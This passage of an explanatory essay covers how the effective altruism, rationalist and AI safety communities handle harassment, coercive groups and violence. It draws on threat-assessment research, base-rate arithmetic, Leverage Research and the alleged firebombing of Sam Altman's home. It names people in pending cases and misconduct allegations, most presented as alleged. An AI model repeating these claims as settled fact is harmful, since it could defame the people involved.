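# How intellectual communities detect and respond to dangerous members

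## What counts as a dangerous member, and who can act in a community without a centre

An intellectual community is a group of people whose shared ideas lead them to read each other's work, collaborate and sometimes live together. Like any large group, it includes a few people who harass, abuse, control, defraud or attack others. A university or company that learns of such a person can hold a hearing and dismiss them. Many intellectual communities have no common employer, membership list or court, but people in them must still decide whom to warn, whom to turn away and when to call the police.

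Charities, schools and churches use the term "safeguarding" for the rules and practices by which an organisation tries to prevent abuse by its own people and respond when it occurs. Safeguarding assumes an organisation, so it is harder to apply to a decentralised community, where many separate bodies run events, forums, housing, jobs and grants, and none can admit people to the whole community or expel them from it. The communities around effective altruism, rationalism and AI safety are decentralised in this way, and they are unusually well documented because their members argue about these matters publicly and at length.

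### Three overlapping communities

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to do the most good they can with the money and working hours they give away. According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), it took shape about 15 years ago and has no leader or spokesperson. Kleske (2026), in the critical primer *Rationalists*, traces the older rationalist community to internet forums of the early 2000s and to the hope that people could overcome their cognitive biases by reasoning explicitly with probabilities. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, writes as a neighbour of the community rather than a member, and describes its growth from a single blog around 2006 into a range of institutions. AI safety is the field of research on how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Many of its members came to it through one of these two movements,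 though many others did not.

People move between all three. In October 2026 three volunteers began collecting reports of harassment and discrimination in AI safety, and their own careers are examples. Lorenz (2026), in *Discrimination in AI safety*, writes that she went from AI Safety Support to the conference team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and then to FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. A second volunteer also worked on CEA's conferences before joining Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker. At Constellation, which runs fellowships for AI safety researchers, one programme manager had already passed through five other organisations in or near the field. So when one body turns someone away, both that person and the person who complained may already have friends at the next.

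### Four kinds of danger

Sexual misconduct ranges from unwanted advances to assault. It usually happens without witnesses, so the evidence is two people's accounts, perhaps some messages, and whatever one of them told a friend afterwards. Alter (2023), in *Effective Altruism Has a Sexual Harassment Problem, Women Say*, reported seven women's allegations of harassment, coercion or sexual assault within the movement. A single account may leave the facts unclear, so a community needs somewhere to take reports, a fair way to hear the other side, and a way to notice when two reports concern the same person.

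Coercive control is a pattern of isolation, surveillance and rule-setting by which one person comes to govern another's daily life. It is most extreme in high-demand groups, which take over most of their members' time, relationships, housing or beliefs. Journalists often call these groups "cults", a word whose meaning scholars dispute. Much of the evidence is a member's withdrawal from their earlier life, such as when they stop seeing old friends, move in with the group or hand over their savings. Members may never complain, because they may not think of what is happening as harm, or may stand to lose a home and a job by leaving. Barring the leader from a conference does little to help them, and barring the members themselves probably makes things worse, because it cuts them off from the outsiders they still meet. A place to stay and a friend who has kept in touch may help them more than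 any ban.

Violence is much rarer, and it may come without any earlier complaint. When there are warning signs, such as a threat, a weapon or talk of a plan, other people have often seen or heard them. Prosecutors have charged people linked to the Zizians, a small group from the rationalist fringe, with murder. Less extreme cases also reach community staff. In *Our team's work on interpersonal harm in the community*, Wise (2022) describes a conference applicant who had been accused in an earlier report of deliberately putting another member in physical danger and sending threatening messages. Written correspondence appeared to support the report, and Wise refused the application. When violence is involved, nobody can wait for a pattern of reports, and the first call may have to be to the police.

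Evidence of serious dishonesty by powerful members is found in ledgers, contracts and CVs, which ordinary members never see. Sam Bankman-Fried was once the best-known figure in effective altruism. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Most of those who lost money were customers with no connection to the movement. A hotline for complaints about behaviour at events would not have uncovered the shortfall in FTX's accounts. Auditors, independent board members and funders who insist on seeing the accounts have a better chance of detecting such fraud.

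One person can be dangerous in several of these ways, and the boundary is vague at the mild end. Wise's colleagues use the internal label "risky actor" work for everything from needlessly harsh behaviour to deliberate sexual assault. The term "dangerous member" is useful only if it is limited to people towards the serious end of that range and excludes those who are merely rude or whose opinions others find repugnant.

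### Two ways of being wrong

Whoever decides can make a false positive, acting against someone who was not dangerous, or a false negative, failing to act against someone who was. Wise lists this trade-off first among those she is not sure her team has balanced correctly. Two of her cases from roughly 2021 show how these errors can arise. In one, a grantmaker had heard vague reports of misconduct by someone in its field. Wise tracked down the source and found that the concern was more minor than the rumour, so a refusal based on the rumour would have been a false positive. In the other, a member of a local group reported unwanted touching but did not want the other person to learn of the report, so Wise could suggest only limited steps to the organiser. If the report was accurate, the other person may have carried on much as before.

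How often each error occurs depends partly on the base rate, meaning how common the danger is in the whole group. Violence is very rare, so most people who show some supposed sign of it will never hurt anyone. Harassment is more common, and a specific complaint about it is much stronger evidence than an odd manner.

No good base rates exist for these communities. Wise's team handled 19 cases of interpersonal harm in those twelve months, in a movement of thousands. That figure includes only what people chose to report, and in several of the 19 cases she found little or nothing to act on. Her impression that effective altruism is "not that different" from other communities is based on anecdote, and she presents it as such.

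### Who holds which gate

A gatekeeper is any body that controls access to one thing members want. In a decentralised community, only gatekeepers have practical power over a dangerous person, and that person can get around any of them.

| Gatekeeper | What it can withhold | What stays out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Forum (the EA Forum, LessWrong) | An account, the right to post | Private messages elsewhere, a blog of one's own |
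| Conference (EA Global) | Admission, a speaking slot, a recruiting booth | Parties and meetings nearby on the same weekend |
| Workshop or fellowship | A place, a mentor, a stipend | Contacts that a past participant has already made |
| Shared workspace | A desk and a key | The same job, done from home |
| Group house | A room, invitations to its events | A room in the next house; the legal rights of a sitting tenant |
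| Funder | Its own grants; through grant conditions, some say over its grantees' rules | Other donors' money |
| Employer | A job, a favourable reference | A job with anyone else |

Funders have the longest reach of these, because they can set grant conditions for organisations they do not run. Lorenz and the other two volunteers plan to ask several large funders to require minimum standards on harassment from every organisation they support.

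A hiring decision in 2026 showed the limits of a single gatekeeper's power. Manifund, a charitable funding platform, hired Caroline Ellison, who had run the trading firm Alameda Research and gone to prison for her part in the FTX fraud. In *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026), Austin Chen of Manifund argued that she had admitted her faults, helped repay creditors in full and served her time, and that Manifund needed able people. Ellison, who had used the pseudonym Carol at work for two months, wrote that she was deeply sorry and understood why people might not want to work with her.

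CEA's chief executive, Zachary Robinson, thought the decision was wrong, but he also wrote that "nobody runs EA, including CEA", and that Manifund could hire whom it liked. CEA did control its own programmes, and he announced that it would stop giving Manifund a platform in them, such as recruiting booths at its events. Within a fortnight, Toon (2026) reported in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* that the hire had backfired on Manifund. A court had already established the facts, so detection had not failed, but no one could make the decision for the whole community.

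### The Community Health team

The Community Health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is the nearest thing to a central safeguarding office. It handles complaints about people in effective altruism and dates from 2015. CEA's *Meet the team* lists five members as of late 2026: Julia Wise, who leads the team; three community liaisons; and an associate who coordinates projects and analyses the team's work.

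Most of their work is talking to people. Wise, Low and Darnell describe listening to the person who raises a concern, advising local organisers, speaking to the person whose behaviour caused the problem, and referring people to an employer, a lawyer or the police. They can also tell other groups about a problem, recommend against someone for a role such as community organising and, very rarely, warn the public. Organisers are free to ignore their advice.

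Their firmest power is over CEA's own conferences, though even there the extent of their authority is unclear. In 2022 Wise described telling applicants herself that they could not attend. CEA has since said that the team is not responsible for admissions to events such as EA Global, though it often gives input. An applicant whom CEA turns away may find it hard to tell whether the team made the decision or only advised on it.

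Many people expect more of the team than this. Chana Messinger, then one of its managers, agreed with a critic that the team was not "the EA police" and wrote that it did not see pursuing justice as its mission. She disagreed that it seldom used what it knew, since advising on other people's decisions was part of its daily work. Outsiders have trouble checking either view because the team rarely publishes findings and the public usually doesn't hear about the cases it handles well.

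The organisation around the team, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), has meanwhile grown more powerful. It runs EA Global, the EA Forum, online courses and an Oxford office that also houses about fifty people from other organisations. EA Funds, a grantmaker, joined it in the summer of 2025. In 2026 EA Funds is also taking over evaluating grants for professional city and national groups, according to CEA's *Transitioning the Community Building Grants program*. One of the community liaisons advises EA Funds. The team still has no formal veto over grants or office space, but its advice now reaches the people who decide more directly.

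That closeness becomes a problem when the complaint concerns someone powerful. Under the team's rules, a team member who is a close friend, housemate or former partner of the accused tries to hand the case to a colleague. If the accused is a senior leader or controls the team's funding, the team consults CEA's leadership or lawyers about alternatives, such as paying for an outside opinion. The problem arose when Wise received complaints about Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a trustee of CEA's parent charity, who later apologised and resigned.

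The team is also not CEA's human resources department. In autumn 2024 a CEA employee gave HR a document of complaints about a colleague that included an account of her sexual assault. CEA did not open an investigation into the document until she went to its legal team in August 2025. Robinson has apologised to her and called CEA's mistakes serious.

In AI safety, the comparable posts belong to individual organisations. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, has a safeguarding contact. Under PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol*, this person can issue warnings, suspend people while a concern is under review, and ban them permanently from all PauseAI spaces. If there is a risk of serious harm, the contact may also act without the consent of the person who reported it. Wise's practice in 2022 was never to break a reporter's confidence for the good of the community,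 though the Community Health team's newer policy makes exceptions for some crimes and for misconduct by staff of its parent organisation. PauseAI's powers are broader than the team's but apply only within PauseAI. The protocol includes an independent route for complaints about the safeguarding contact or senior leaders, but the outside adviser's name is still "to be confirmed".

### Institutions that face the same problem

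Older institutions have dealt with dangerous members under very different structures. In a hierarchical church such as the Roman Catholic Church, every parish priest answers to a bishop, who can remove him from ministry or quietly move him to another parish. In a church of self-governing congregations, each congregation hires and dismisses its own pastor, and a national body such as the Southern Baptist Convention can at most cut ties with a congregation.

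International aid agencies are separate employers that compete for the same staff and often hire in a hurry, so a worker dismissed by one can apply to another. In a licensed profession such as medicine, a regulator can remove a practitioner from the register, which makes it illegal for them to keep practising. A learned society, an association of scholars in one discipline, can withdraw membership, prizes and entry to its meetings, but the scholar keeps their university post.

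The self-governing congregations come closest to a decentralised community. Their local bodies share beliefs, people and a reputation, and no one above them can remove an individual. CEA was in much the same position with Manifund, because it could withdraw its own cooperation but could not undo the appointment. The aid agencies are the better comparison for hiring, and a learned society looks much like CEA's conference business.

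Intellectual communities differ from these institutions in three ways. First, much of the safeguarding in churches and schools is meant to protect children, and it relies on criminal record checks, duties to report and the rule that children cannot consent. Most people in intellectual communities are adults, and their disputes often concern consent, differences of status, or conduct that breaks no law. Second, nobody needs a licence to do AI safety research or start a reading group, and no regulator can forbid it. Third, the aid agencies' methods depend on employment contracts. An aid worker has a personnel file, is subject to a disciplinary procedure, and has a former manager whom the next employer can call. None of this may be true of a conference guest, a housemate or the holder of a small grant.

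## Recognising warning signs

Whoever admits a stranger to a conference or forum has no employer's records to consult and can judge the stranger only by what that person has said and done in front of other members. Researchers have studied this kind of evidence most closely in cases of violence, where missing a sign does the most harm and false alarms are most likely.

### What threat assessors look for

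Threat assessment is a structured judgement, usually made by a team, of whether a person is moving towards violence and how to lower the risk. Much of it goes back to the US Secret Service, which guards the president. In a 1990s study for the agency, Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil examined 83 people who had attacked a prominent person in the United States, or approached one with a weapon, since 1949. Fewer than one in ten had sent a threat to the target or the police. Fein and Vossekuil concluded that making a threat is different from posing one, and that no profile of age, background or diagnosis identifies attackers. Most of the 83 had prepared, though, and other people can sometimes notice preparation.

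Assessors therefore look at behaviour, and especially at change. Each of the usual signs also has a much commoner, harmless explanation.

| Sign | What assessors mean by it | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Telling a third party, in speech or writing, of an intention to do harm | A joke, a boast, anger that passes |
| Fixation | A growing preoccupation with a person or cause, while work and friendships suffer | Devotion to a job or a subject |
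| Acquiring means | Getting a weapon, finding a target's address, rehearsing, travelling to the place | A hobby, an ordinary trip |
| Last-resort outlook | A belief that time has run out and only violence is left | Despair, or gloomy politics |
| Sudden withdrawal | Dropping friends, work or online groups without explanation | Depression, a new job, a new baby |

Fixation and a last-resort outlook are harder to interpret in AI safety than in other communities. Employers in the field hire people for their preoccupation with a single cause, and many members soberly predict that little time remains. An assessor has to listen for narrower signs, such as hostility focused on one named executive, or a shift from "we have little time" to "nothing lawful will work". Leakage and acquiring means are easier to interpret, because hardly anyone in any community announces an attack or buys the materials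 for one.

A team that learns of a warning sign first asks whether anyone is in immediate danger. If so, somebody calls the police and the team postpones its assessment. Otherwise the team finds out exactly what the person said and what led up to it, and talks to people who know the person in different settings, such as a housemate, a colleague and a relative. The team asks what the grievance is, whom the person blames, whether they could get a weapon, and what has recently gone wrong in their life. It also asks what might still be restraining them, such as a partner, a job or a course of treatment. Usually someone talks to the person directly. The team then agrees on a rough level of concern and a plan, which may be as simple as a weekly phone call, and sets a date to review the case.

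School teams in Virginia use a version of this in which they decide early whether a threat is transient or substantive. An explanation or apology settles a transient threat, while the intent behind a substantive threat seems to persist. When Dewey Cornell and colleagues at the University of Virginia first tried the method in 35 schools, the teams judged about 70% of 188 threats to be transient.

### What the studies of attackers found

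Most attackers worry somebody beforehand. In 2002 Vossekuil, Fein and colleagues published a study of 37 attacks at American schools between 1974 and 2000, based on investigators' files, court records and interviews with ten of the attackers. In about four out of five attacks, at least one other person had known that the attacker was considering or planning an attack, and that person was nearly always a friend, schoolmate or sibling. The Secret Service later examined 173 attacks in public places between 2016 and 2020 and found that about three quarters of the 180 attackers had behaved in ways that concerned the people around them.

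In a study the FBI published in 2018, James Silver, Andre Simons and Sarah Craun examined the case files of 63 active shooters, people who had tried to kill others in a populated place, from 2000 to 2013. On average, each had shown between four and five kinds of worrying behaviour. A little over half had revealed their intention beforehand, and about three quarters had spent a week or more planning.

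For 83% of the shooters, at least one person who noticed something had raised it with the shooter. For 54%, at least one had done nothing, and for 41%, at least one had told the police. The figures overlap because most shooters had several people around them. They suggest that failure to notice was seldom the main obstacle, although in most cases nobody told the police.

All of these researchers began with people who had attacked and worked backwards. They could count how many attackers had shown a sign, but not how many people show the same sign and never hurt anyone. If half of all shooters talked about killing, but so did many angry teenagers who never shot anyone, the talk would be a poor way to identify shooters. A witness who has just heard about a murder will also remember an odd remark that they would otherwise have forgotten. The FBI team chose cases whose files were full enough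 to study, which may favour shooters whom many people had noticed. The samples also leave out people whom a worried friend talked out of attacking.

The TRAP-18, devised by the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy, is a checklist of eighteen items for judging whether someone may carry out an ideological attack alone. Eight items concern recent behaviour, including leakage, fixation, preparation, last-resort thinking, and identification, which means seeing oneself as a warrior or as the heir of earlier attackers. The other ten are longer-standing features, such as a personal grievance or a thwarted career. In 2016, Meloy and Paul Gill applied the checklist to 111 lone-actor terrorists and found that about 70% showed at least half of the items, but the sample again included no non-terrorists for comparison.

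In 2019 Meloy and colleagues added a comparison group of people who had worried the security services but had not attacked. Preparation, identification, last-resort thinking and a burst of activity were more common among the attackers, though the whole sample was only a few dozen people. The result may help a team decide which of its open cases is most urgent. It can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary forum member would score highly, because everyone in the comparison group had already alarmed an investigator.

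### The base-rate calculation

A calculation with invented figures shows why that missing number matters. Suppose that 2 people in a community of 10,000 will attempt serious violence, and that a warning sign appears in 80% of those who will and 2% of everyone else. Few real signs are likely to separate people this well.

| | Will attempt violence | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the sign | 1.6 | 200 | about 202 |
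| Does not show it | 0.4 | 9,798 | about 9,798 |

About 200 people show the sign, and fewer than 1% of them are dangerous. The sign still raises the chance that a given person is dangerous about fortyfold, from 1 in 5,000 to roughly 1 in 126. But a community that excluded everyone who showed it would wrongly exclude about 200 people, and would still have a better than one-in-three chance of missing at least one of the two dangerous people. Exclusion also does not stop someone from carrying out an attack, and it cuts them off from the people who might have noticed the next sign.

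The sign is better used as a reason to look more closely. If a team checks those 202 people for a second sign that is equally telling and unrelated to the first, about 4 harmless people and 1.3 dangerous ones will show both. Anyone in that small group has about a one in four chance of being dangerous, which is enough to justify a call to the family or the police. In practice the second sign adds less than this, because real signs are usually related. A fixated person, for example, is also more likely to sound desperate.

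When a harm is more common, an equally accurate warning sign is more often right about the people who show it. If 200 of the 10,000 were going to harass someone, and a sign of harassment worked equally well, 45% of the people who showed it would be harassers.

Some experimental evidence suggests that threat assessment can take the place of exclusion. In 2012 Cornell and colleagues reported a randomised trial in 40 Virginia schools, in which half the schools trained threat assessment teams and the other half carried on as before. During one school year, 201 students made threats. Those in schools with teams had about four times the odds of receiving counselling and about a third of the odds of a long suspension, compared with those in the other schools. The researchers could not test whether the teams prevented attacks, because attacks are far too rare to study in 40 schools over one year.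 Schools can also summon students, call their parents and bring in a counsellor, none of which a forum moderator can do.

### The PauseAI case

In April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a suburb of Houston, became the suspect in an attack on the head of an AI company. About two years earlier he had joined a server that the AI safety group PauseAI runs on the chat platform Discord. Anyone may join the server, and he had posted messages there before the attack.

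*Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Villalobos (2026), alleges that at 3:37 a.m. on 10 April a man threw a lit Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate, and that at about five o'clock he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Nobody was hurt. According to the complaint, security staff said he told them he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. The police who arrested him reportedly found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document headed "Your Last Warning", which stated that he had killed or tried to kill Altman and listed the names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors.

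He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* lists eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, and two federal charges, the more serious of which carries five to twenty years in prison. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the incident "a property crime at best" and attributed it to an acute mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, responded that she had seen no evidence of mental illness and that he had understood what he believed was his mission. A judge later granted the defence's request for a mental health evaluation (Newsday, 2026).

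At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which suspends a case while the defendant receives treatment, but the defence was not yet asking for it. Ward said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. The state case had not yet reached trial, so what he did and his state of mind were still only alleged.

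PauseAI's moderators had seen very little from the man who attacked Sam Altman's home. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) counts 34 messages from him in about two years, none of which explicitly called for violence. He had no role in the group, attended no events and joined no campaigns. Moderators thought one message was ambiguous and warned him as a precaution. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) links the warning to an early December 2025 post in which he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A moderator replied that calls for violence would lead to a ban.

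Elsewhere he was less guarded:

- In an exchange with the hosts of a podcast about AI, he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", as Duffy, in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, reported for CNN. The phrase alludes to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of a health insurer.
- On the forum of Stop AI, a separate protest group, he introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. After a firm yes he stopped posting there, according to a public statement by the group that Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, quoted.
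- Between January and March 2026 he published six long posts on the newsletter site Substack. In one, "A Eulogy for Man", he described a Warrior who is willing to die for his ideas and "willing to kill too".
- On the day of the attack, Villalobos believes, he emailed a version of the document to people at his former college.

According to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026), he had also travelled to San Francisco, where he checked into a hotel on 6 April, four days before the attack, and police later searched for an unidentified young woman who had phoned the hotel to request a late checkout for him. Together, these signs resemble several items on the TRAP-18: talking to third parties about violence, identifying with a warrior, feeling that time is short, and preparing for an attack. But they were spread across a chat server, a forum, a podcast,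 a newsletter and a hotel register, and PauseAI's moderators were responsible only for the chat server.

After the news broke, PauseAI banned the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman, and a moderator began deleting his messages, as was routine for banned users. Colleagues stopped the deletion when they realised that investigators might need the messages. The routine makes sense for spammers but not for anyone who may be dangerous. His old posts were the only record of how his tone had changed, and the group needed them to support its account of what it had known. Moderators can avoid this problem by saving a copy of all of a user's messages before banning them. Discord separately banned him from its whole service for "off-platform behavior" (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*).

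It is hard to write a workable rule that would have caught Moreno-Gama. If PauseAI had banned people for ambiguous calls to act, it would have removed many harmless members, because campaigners say "it's time to act" every day. Moreno-Gama would have lost access to a server on which he hardly posted, and his silence on Stop AI's forum suggests that he would have gone on writing elsewhere. A rule requiring such messages to be reported to the police would have worked no better, since the December post names no target or method.

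A rule of looking closer is more likely to work, though timing would have been a problem. A moderator who searched for his other writing on the day of the warning could not have found his Substack posts, because he didn't publish the first until January. Someone would have had to look again in February or March, connect the accounts, and perhaps ask Stop AI whether it knew him. A private message asking what he had meant by "act" would have taken a few minutes. It might have led him to say something alarming, put him in touch with someone who could calm him down, or got no reply.

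After any warning that touches on violence, the most one can reasonably ask a volunteer moderator to do is save the messages, ask the person what they meant, read what they publish under the same name, and check again a couple of months later. In Moreno-Gama's case, these steps would have had some chance of raising serious concern by March, but it is doubtful that they would have led to anything the police could use. His parents, who said he had recently begun to have mental health problems, were probably better placed to notice a change than anyone on Discord, but they may never have seen what he wrote there.

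Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, told Goldman that "the warning signs were there all along" and that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young, anxious followers. Such talk may well have shaped what he wrote. But as the arithmetic above shows, these signs are weak evidence that someone is dangerous, since a great many people have read the same warnings and written in the same tone, and almost none of them has attacked anyone. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping groups that want regulation with those that want to destroy technology by force. PauseAI argues that peaceful campaigns give frightened people something lawful to do and someone to urge restraint. That is plausible, but this case is poor evidence for it because he joined the server but took no part in the campaigns.

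### Signs of a high-demand group

The signs of a high-demand group usually build up over months in how a whole household or team lives, so friends have longer to notice them than they do with a lone attacker. The fullest account from inside the rationalist community is Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in August 2025. Brennan, a rationalist writer, interviewed ten people associated with such groups and spoke to others who remembered the community's early days. Brennan discloses that some of the interviewees were former partners or friends. They answered more frankly than they would have to a stranger, but the sample comes from Brennan's own social circle.

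Leverage Research was an independent research organisation that tried to build a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers drew diagrams of one another's goals and beliefs, and practised "belief reporting", in which a person resolves to tell the truth and then says what they "really" believe. Someone who reported not loving their partner might end the relationship over a passing irritation. Some researchers came to think that mental processes could jump between people, and called these processes "demons". The word began as a metaphor, but over time many took the occult more literally. Eventually, in some teams, even deciding whose turn it was to get groceries meant working around other people's beliefs about magic.

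Interviewees who knew Leverage well said that there was no single culprit. A trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might be having panic attacks from her own sessions. Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, centred on one man. Interviewees recalled that when a follower objected to his behaviour, he would consult several others and send the one who agreed with him to persuade the objector. He also taught that everyone outside the group acted from hidden selfish motives, and one former member found this more damaging than anything else that happened there, because it took so long to trust people again.

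Four signs recur in these accounts.

One warning sign is isolation, where members talk mainly to one another and treat outsiders as ignorant or bad. Leverage's researchers lived together, mostly socialised and dated within the organisation, and kept their work secret even from its other teams, so the healthier teams could not see what was going wrong in the rest. In threat assessment, the same sign appears as sudden withdrawal. Several people told Brennan they knew someone had joined the Zizians, a violent fringe group, mainly because that person disappeared from the internet for months.

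**Long sessions on members' own psychology.** Brennan considers a relationship a yellow flag if it consists mostly of talk about psychology and social dynamics. It becomes a red flag if the conversations are tense, last many hours, crowd out other activities, or dwell on the feelings of the people in the room. One interviewee remembered ten-hour discussions of whether eating the last crisp meant that someone intended to let their comrades down.

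One warning sign is that a group's work has no external test of success. Teams at Leverage that had something practical to finish, such as the one that developed a cryptocurrency, tended to stay saner than those that studied one another. Programmers can check whether a program runs, but almost no evidence can disprove a theory about a housemate's hidden motives.

**One organisation provides work, housing and therapy.** Leverage gave its researchers meals, transport and help in a mental health crisis, and handled their post. Much of this was probably kindness, but someone who gets a salary, a bedroom and a therapist from one organisation risks losing all three by objecting. Some people who left Leverage felt helpless afterwards.

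Brennan also talked to people from groups that demanded a great deal but did little harm, which gives the study a comparison group that the FBI's work on shooters lacked. Benton House, the first rationalist group house, recruited talented young people who believed they were helping to save the world. Mike Blume arrived there depressed, lonely and out of work, and by Brennan's account the community helped him learn real skills and become more stable. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches workshops on clearer thinking, tested its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped the techniques that did not seem to help. Benton House also had idealism, intensity and vulnerable recruits, so these are weak signs by themselves. The four signs above better distinguish the harmful groups from the others, but with so few groups, and with everyone knowing how each story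 ended, it would be easy to find a pattern that isn't there.

Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the beliefs themselves had driven events, whereas scholars of such groups often treat the doctrine as incidental and attribute the harm to threats, lost sleep and isolation. Brennan therefore advises distrusting any long, abstract chain of reasoning, especially one that concludes that hurting people is fine or that only one thing matters. This seems a sound rule for one's own thinking, but using it to spot dangerous people would flag a large part of a community whose members enjoy long chains of reasoning and often believe that one problem outweighs the rest. Isolation and all-night sessions are easier for a friend to notice, and fewer harmless people show these signs.

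There may also be nothing special to explain. One interviewee suggested that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, "just more interestingly dysfunctional", since a murder with an unusual philosophy behind it gets retold more often than an ordinary one. Brennan takes this seriously, and points out that other Bay Area circles, such as the Esalen Institute, have the same interest in inward-looking group psychology. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small rationalist groups with very strange beliefs, some of which did no harm. Nobody has measured how often such groups form. A researcher would need to know how many rationalist houses, projects and circles there have been, and would need comparable figures for, say, graduate students, start-ups or meditation centres. Without that comparison, nobody can be sure that rationalists produce unusually many such groups, as the title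 of Brennan's article assumes.

A friend who sees these signs can respond without knowing the rate, because the useful response takes little effort and does no harm if the worry proves mistaken. Brennan advises staying friends, talking about ordinary things, and not attacking the group or forcing the member to defend it. At rationalist parties, by contrast, Leverage's researchers kept having to justify or apologise for where they worked, so they went to fewer parties and lost touch with many of the people who might have noticed that something was wrong.

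## Getting reports made and keeping them connected

People who notice that a friend has changed, or who have been harmed themselves, can protect others only by telling someone able to act. Most victims never do, and those who talk about it often tell different people, perhaps a housemate in one city and an event organiser in another, so each listener hears about what looks like a single incident.

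### How much goes unreported, and for how long

The largest body of testimony on delay comes from Australia, where a royal commission into child sexual abuse in institutions heard 6,875 survivors in private between 2013 and 2017. They had taken 23.9 years on average to disclose the abuse, according to *The power of disclosure* by Milroy (2018), one of the commissioners. Bravehearts' *Research + Reform* gives averages of 25.7 years for men and 20.6 for women, and reports that 57% told nobody until they were adults. About one in ten first disclosed the abuse in their session with a commissioner.

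In *Private sessions*, by the Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse, many survivors recall speaking up as children and being ignored, disbelieved or punished by adults, after which they kept silent for decades. These survivors volunteered to testify and most were over 50, so the average length of their silence may not apply to children today. That average also excludes people who still haven't told anyone.

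Adults in universities also rarely report harassment. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, found in a 2018 study that making a formal report was the least common response to sexual harassment among women in science, engineering and medicine. They cited a survey in which about 6% of harassed graduate students had made one. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) cites a 2005 survey of American students in which 7% of those who had experienced harassment told a college employee and 35% told nobody.

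The US armed forces have newer figures, because they survey their members confidentially every two years. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Sexual Assault in the Military Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) estimates that about 33% of service members who experienced unwanted sexual contact reported it, up from 25% two years earlier. Reports fell over that period, from 7,266 to 6,843, but the rate rose because the estimated number of victims fell faster, from about 29,000 to 20,500. Protect Our Defenders, an advocacy group for military survivors, warned in *New Pentagon Report Claims Progress* (2026) that fear of reporting might be driving the numbers. Fear could easily explain fewer reports, but it would explain the lower estimate of victims only if people also hid incidents from a confidential questionnaire.

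Service members who did not report an incident most often said that nothing would be done, the incident was not serious enough, or they worried about a backlash from colleagues. A reporting system has to address all three concerns, but most designs address only one or two.

### The cost of going first

The first person to complain about a repeat offender takes the largest risk, because if nobody else comes forward, it is her word against his, and he can call her unstable or vindictive. A second complainant is not alone in accusing him. Ayres and Unkovic compare victims to hungry penguins at the edge of the ice, none of whom wants to dive first in case there is a killer whale in the water.

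Some victims are also unsure whether what happened counts as misconduct. A student may not know what to make of a professor's lingering hug until she hears that he has done the same to others. By then, her complaint looks weaker. The blog Women in Astronomy (2014) pointed out that people tend to attack the first accuser hardest and then dismiss later ones as copycats.

In 2023, women told TIME what it had been like to be the first to speak up about harassment in effective altruism. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan had written on the EA Forum in November 2022 that the movement's culture was hostile to women, without giving details of the harassment that prompted her post. She took the post down after one commenter called it "bigoted" against polyamorous people and another said it would "pollute the epistemic environment".

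Another account came from a group house in San Francisco where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. In late 2021 a woman accused her former boyfriend, who co-led the house, of sexual misconduct. The female co-leader, who had a complaint of her own, told the other residents about the accusation, and both women said the residents then turned on the co-leader. A mediator known in the community held two or three sessions by video. The co-leader remembers the mediator saying that the worst possible outcome was for the man's career to be destroyed, and that they should never go to the police. Both women said they went to the police, who confirmed that they had two reports.

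The man denied both allegations and said his former girlfriend had raised hers only months after a messy breakup. The mediator told TIME that others had misrepresented her words. She often advises against involving the police because she thinks it can retraumatise people. She said she believed the women and that she had not handled any of these situations perfectly.

Wise acknowledged that harassment occurred but questioned whether the movement caused it. She said she had received about 20 complaints a year for seven years, and that some of the accused had attended one event years earlier. In forum debates about press coverage that spring, some members objected that many of the cases were old and that organisers had already excluded several of the men. Others replied that most victims never talk to a journalist, so the published cases were probably a fraction of the total.

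The article gives better evidence about reporting than about how common harassment is in effective altruism, since it began with women who had something to report. The reporter interviewed more than 30 people and checked the women's accounts against messages and with friends they had told at the time. Many of the women had not spoken about their experiences before, although the movement had had a named contact for complaints since 2015. Two of the women had met the same man several years apart, and each made an allegation against him. The reporter could notice this because both had talked to her.

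### A named contact person

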